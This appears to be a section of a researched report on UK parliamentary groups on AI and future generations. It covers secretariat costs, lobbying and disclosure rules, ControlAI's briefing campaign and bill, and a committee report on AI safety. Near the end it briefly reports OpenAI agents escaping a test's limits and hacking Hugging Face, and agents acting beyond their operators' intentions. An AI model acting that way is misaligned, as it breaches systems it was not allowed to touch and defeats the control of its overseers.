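Spending of £63,500 over 13 months is about £58,600 a year, or £34,500 for each full-time post. The pay rates in the impact report give a slightly higher total, around £67,000, if everyone worked for the whole period. Both totals are low for the work involved. Hilton's full-time rate was £35,000 a year and Brian earned £32,000. Baylon received £10,700 for the whole period, far below her usual consulting fees. Travel, events and other office costs came to £3,100. Prices have since risen by more than a quarter, so the same team would cost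 well over £70,000 a year in 2026, even at those modest salaries.

Many groups declare much less. The table combines figures from mySociety's log of the Register with two entries from 2026.

| Group | Secretariat | Declared value |
|---|---|---|
| East of England | Inflect, a consultancy | £55,501 to £57,000 |
| Hydrogen | Connect, a consultancy | £51,001 to £52,500 |
| Data and Emerging Technologies | Policy Connect | £37,501 to £39,000 |
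| Innovation start-ups | Capital Counsel | £25,501 to £27,000 |
| Children | National Children's Bureau | £19,501 to £21,000 |
| Climate, Nature and Security | Climate Change & (In)Security Project | £4,501 to £6,000 |

Some groups cost far more. The one on anti-corruption and responsible tax declared at least £147,001 for the year to July 2025, according to mySociety. The Data and Emerging Technologies group is the closest comparison for an organisation interested in AI, and its chair, Zeichner, was also the first chair of the Future Generations group. Policy Connect can spread the cost of an office and experienced staff across its several APPGs, while a new organisation with one group has to pay for all of that itself.

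A declared value may differ from what the secretariat actually costs, however. A group usually registers the value near the start of the year it covers, so it is partly a forecast. The group on future homes, skills and innovation declared at least £33,001 in October 2025 and cut the figure to £12,001 in December. Organisations can also calculate the value of their service to the group in different ways. A consultancy may declare its fee, which includes a profit, while a charity may count only some staff hours. The value may leave out research and campaigns if staff do them in another role, as Hilton and Baylon did with the risk paper. Someone planning a group should start from the salaries it will need and use the Register as a rough check.

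### How the group lapsed and came back

In early 2024 Baylon, the only member of staff, flew to the United States to care for her family after an emergency. She had no steady income to hire cover. According to Hilton's retrospective, the group had no secretariat from then on and came off the Register in March. The transition to the new APPG rules ended that same month, which was bad timing for a group with nobody to do the paperwork. Hilton blamed the missing secretariat and did not mention the rules.

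Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025, so it has no separate successor. It registered again with new officers, was holding events by November, and ran a joint event with its Ukrainian counterpart in December. The similarly named *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG* listed on Parallel Parliament, first registered in June 2025, is a separate project that a team at SOAS University of London runs to involve young people in politics.

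Most of the group's work relied on a few people, so a long membership list did not protect it. Of the 108 members in 2021, the staff counted seven MPs and at least four peers as willing to champion the subject. Each main result also had one parliamentarian behind it: Rees called for the Lords committee, Whitford took the proposal to her party, and Bird introduced the bill. An organisation that cannot name such people before it founds a group is unlikely to find them by recruiting members afterwards.

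The group also depended on few funders. By June 2022 it had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. At the start of 2021, Hilton had failed to raise enough to expand. He took another job and cut his work for the group to about a day a week, which left a junior colleague as its only full-time staff member. He has since wondered whether he should have stayed on unpaid, though he thinks he probably achieved more elsewhere. He left the project completely at the end of 2025. Baylon was still working with the group and looking for donors to fund her.

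## Influence, lobbying and who pays

The secretariat of the Future Generations group drafted members' speeches, briefed their colleagues and raised the money for its own salaries. This gave members help they could not have afforded themselves, but it also let a few donors pay for work that reached the Commons under an MP's name. Critics of APPGs think outsiders can buy too much influence this way. Defenders answer that most groups would otherwise have no staff.

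### The charge against outside secretariats

Critics have long seen APPGs as "a backdoor for big money and foreign governments", according to *Double standards* (2023), an article by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption. The Committee on Standards found a "significant risk of improper access and influence" by companies and hostile foreign actors, and a "real possibility" that commercial lobbying had led to the creation of some groups. Thangam Debbonaire, then shadow Leader of the House, read out both findings in the July 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament).

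Sir Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee, told the House that a commercial interest could gain "a kind of accreditation" from the APPG name. He worried most about public relations or lobbying companies acting as secretariats, because they have a financial reason to keep creating groups. He also complained that members make their groups' reports look like select committee reports, and that broadcasters then attribute the groups' reports to a "Committee of MPs".

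Deidre Brock, for the Scottish National Party, cited research by the *Guardian* and openDemocracy that put donations to APPGs at £25 million since 2018, more than half from the private sector. These figures don't show what the donors got in return. Debbonaire, who supported the reform, said she was describing a risk and had no particular experience of improper lobbying through a group.

Defenders have three replies. The first is that groups declare their benefits, so anyone can see who pays. This was only partly true before the reform. When openDemocracy asked 190 groups for their accounts, which they had to provide on request, half failed to provide them. Groups must now produce a yearly statement, but nobody routinely checks that they do.

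Another reply is that members stay in control of their groups. Martin Vickers, a Conservative MP, said he founded a group on freeports because he thought the policy would help his constituency. He said he knew port operators would like it too, but they had not lobbied him. A shared interest is therefore weak evidence of capture. But members need time to control a group, and Bryant said one member was an officer of 88 groups. Sir Peter Bottomley, then the longest-serving MP, said later in the debate that he was that member.

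The third reply is that small groups have no other staff. Tim Loughton, who chaired the APPG for Children, said the National Children's Bureau gave the group its time and paid for rooms, and members received no money. He said the group's report on police searches of children led to a change in official guidance, at a time when the Home Affairs Committee could not cover the subject. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat, added that smaller parties have no automatic right to select committee seats, so they rely more on APPGs to be heard.

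These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that members personally receive the money, but a weaker one to concerns about the secretariat's influence over what members hear, because even an honest and fully declared secretariat proposes the speakers and writes the first draft.

### What the tighter rules did to small groups

Loughton and Bottomley supported more transparency but thought the new rules would drive out harmless groups. Vickers said groups on rare diseases might struggle to find 20 members. Bottomley thought a group on 12-step recovery from addiction was useful but unlikely to meet the threshold.

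The figure of "nearly 300" comes from a mySociety analysis reported by Byline Times. It found that the number of groups fell from 722 to 444 within a month, a loss of 278, or 39%. The reform reduced country and subject groups by similar proportions, 43% and 38%, although country groups had attracted the worst publicity over foreign trips.

Some of the loss was probably temporary. PoliticsHome counted 553 groups before the July 2024 general election, about a hundred more than mySociety had found in April. All groups lapse at an election. Only 138 had registered by 9 October, compared with 355 at a similar stage after the 2019 election, although the 2024 count followed a summer recess.

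Charities blamed the rules. The British Liver Trust said it had become harder to find the necessary officers, and none of its group's previous members had won re-election. Max Appeal, a small charity for people with a rare genetic syndrome, had struggled with the 74-page guide. The Labour MP Sharon Hodgson said that smaller groups were "wiped out" while some that the Committee had wanted to curb survived. She found it hard to recruit the opposition officer that each group needs because there were only 121 Conservative MPs.

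The Committee wanted fewer groups. Bryant told the House that this was "the express intention", because two members of staff could not oversee 762 groups. But paperwork is easiest for organisations with paid staff, so the rules may have favoured the well-funded secretariats that prompted them. Outsiders can also get around the rules by running an unregistered forum. Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, warned MPs to avoid any such forum with a misleadingly official name.

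### Company money and philanthropic money

Most published criticism of APPG funding is about companies and foreign states. Bryant objected more broadly to a group that one member runs "on behalf of a commercial interest or in pursuit of a personal agenda". Donors who fund work on AI risk do not usually expect a profit, but they do have an agenda, so it is fair to ask the same questions about them.

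The case against company money is that firms pay to shape rules they will have to follow. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in early 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The same worry extends beyond APPGs. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford taking a global lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic. Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

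The AI group's declared funders have mostly been professional firms and technology companies, and its advice against regulating research suits firms that sell AI or consult on it. But that advice also followed from what the speakers had said, so the funding does not prove that anyone influenced the advice.

Philanthropic money has drawn less direct criticism, but the Lords committee thought the Government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and too little on opportunities and nearer risks. Many such donors want that focus, and a group that relies on one or two donors with strong views about extinction could produce the same imbalance. In the Future Generations group, however, the staff's interests seem to have shaped the programme more than the donors' did.

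The two kinds of money are also hard to separate. Gabriel Alfour told a Canadian House of Commons committee at the start of his evidence that he had helped to found ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and that he was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Conjecture, an AI safety research firm. Conjecture might benefit if governments demanded safer systems.

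A stricter rule on foreign money could affect philanthropy more than industry. According to Spotlight on Corruption, the Government suggested in 2023 that APPGs be banned from taking funds from any foreign organisation, with checks like those for donations to political parties. A company registered and doing business in the UK would pass, so Google and Meta could probably still fund APPGs through their British companies. An American donor such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported the Future Generations group, might not qualify. The House adopted only the narrower ban on secretariats that foreign governments provide or fund.

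### ControlAI and direct briefing

ControlAI avoided these questions by not working through an APPG. Its staff meet MPs and peers one by one, explain why they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and ask for a public signature. Accounts of the start date range from September to December 2024, with ControlAI giving November. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office.

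The fullest assessment is a 2026 EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest. Many of their figures also come from ControlAI, so the assessment is only partly independent.

ControlAI says it started with no parliamentary contacts and used about three full-time staff, out of 9 to 15 employees, for its work with UK politicians. Staff contacted a parliamentarian, held a briefing, asked them to sign a statement, encouraged them to comment publicly, and then helped with a debate or amendment. The statement describes extinction risk from AI as a global priority, identifies superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

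By 5 May 2026 the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so many supporters probably signed by another route, such as email. Members of the public had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures.

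They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison depends on what one counts:

| Campaign | Support | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 at Westminster, 32 elsewhere | 16 months | Signed a statement on extinction risk |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
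| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined APPGs that it supports |

Counting only MPs, the People's Pledge was much faster than ControlAI, which had fewer than 50. But it had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, while few politicians anywhere had taken a position on extinction from AI. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, is the most relevant comparison for anyone considering an APPG. Its total is higher, but joining a group commits a politician to far less than signing a statement that contains the word "extinction".

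Direct briefing may also have benefited from earlier work by APPGs. Lord Clement-Jones and Dawn Butler, two of the AI group's four officers, signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, as did Bambos Charalambous and Wera Hobhouse, who had worked with the Future Generations group. These politicians may have cared about the subject anyway, but ControlAI was still approaching some people who already knew about it.

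### From signatures to a bill

Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence followed the early briefings. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted the amendment with help from ControlAI. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure on a large scale. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May, according to lgonza.

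Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drew up the text, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill defines the technology partly by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities responsible for national security. It would create criminal offences, restrict work on precursors and require the Government to seek a global ban. The firm noted that such bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

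Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The Government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

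Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later defended refusing by arguing that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without a licence, but this is not a ban on training.

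Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, secured a debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. By then, ControlAI's wording had appeared in an amendment, a bill and a letter, but none of these had changed the law.

### Who has to disclose what

The route with the worst reputation has the strictest disclosure rules.

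| Route | What the public can see | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| APPG secretariat | The value of its help, any third-party payer and, for a consultancy, its clients | How it chose speakers, and most of its private contact with members |
| Consultant lobbyist | The firm and its clients, on a statutory register, if it contacts ministers or permanent secretaries for pay | Contact with backbench MPs and peers |
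| Campaign that briefs MPs with its own staff | Meetings with ministers, in departments' published lists | Meetings with MPs and peers, and who funded them |

The Register of Consultant Lobbyists covers only people who lobby on behalf of paying clients. ControlAI lobbies through its own staff, so it does not appear there, and neither do the in-house lobbyists of large AI companies. MPs must declare gifts or trips worth more than £300, but an informal briefing leaves no public record.

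lgonza and the co-author used the official lists of ministers' meetings to compare access. They found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry had almost nine meetings for every one with anybody else. They accept that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. It does show where companies concentrate their efforts, and it suggests that a debate confined to APPG secretariats would miss most of the lobbying on AI.

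ControlAI voluntarily names its supporters and advertises that it has a draft bill for an MP to introduce. APPG reports must name any outside author on the cover, but this rule does not apply to private members' bills. No parliamentary rule requires a campaign to tell the MPs it briefs who its donors are, though an MP can ask before signing.

### Did the AI group influence "Guardrails for growth"?

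Influence is harder to trace than money. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including a lack of legal powers to examine models or stop their release, no compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. Five of the Committee's eleven members were also on the AI group's membership list in June 2026: Liam Byrne, who chairs the Committee, Dan Aldridge, Sarah Edwards, Alison Griffiths and Leigh Ingham.

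This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The list had 30 of the 650 MPs in the Commons, not counting the officers, so eleven MPs chosen at random would include an average of about 0.5 people from the list. But MPs do not join committees at random, and those interested in business and technology are likely to choose both the committee and the group. Being on the group's list shows that they asked to be there, but not that they attended or that they joined before they had taken an interest in AI safety.

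The Committee's proposals fit poorly with the idea that the group persuaded the members. The Committee wanted controls on training, which the group's January brief had advised against, and on how companies use models internally before release. The two documents agree on some points, such as incident reporting, which one of the group's January speakers had recommended. ControlAI's aims are closer to the Committee's on powers to stop dangerous systems, but only one of the Committee's eleven members, Chris Bloore, was on ControlAI's published list of supporters.

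The Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it opened its inquiry after "fresh whistleblower testimony, safety expert resignations and extreme risk warnings". Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told it on 13 October about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about their evidence, and officials admitted that the Government had not decided how or when to act. The report followed five weeks later.

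The summer's incidents had already put the subject on Parliament's agenda. Onwurah's letter described how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Government's own AI Security Institute had all reported agents taking actions their operators did not intend. MPs also had an impartial House of Commons Library briefing, Rough's *AI safety* (2026), the day before the inquiry opened.

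The Committee was interested in AI before the incidents, but its focus was on growth. Under its previous name, the Business and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on AI, business and work with questions about investment, computing power and Britain's place in the race with the United States and China. The AI group may have helped some members follow the subject. The incidents and the whistleblowers better explain the Committee's shift from growth to safety, because they came just before it and the Committee cited them.

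ControlAI has a stronger claim to credit for its early results, because it had most of its signatures by May, before the July hack. The summer's events could well explain why its bill and letter attracted so much attention in September, when the campaign already had a list of sympathetic MPs to call on.

The same problem arose within a fortnight of the Committee's report. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne wrote that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the principles in his committee's report. But Burnham had quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models.
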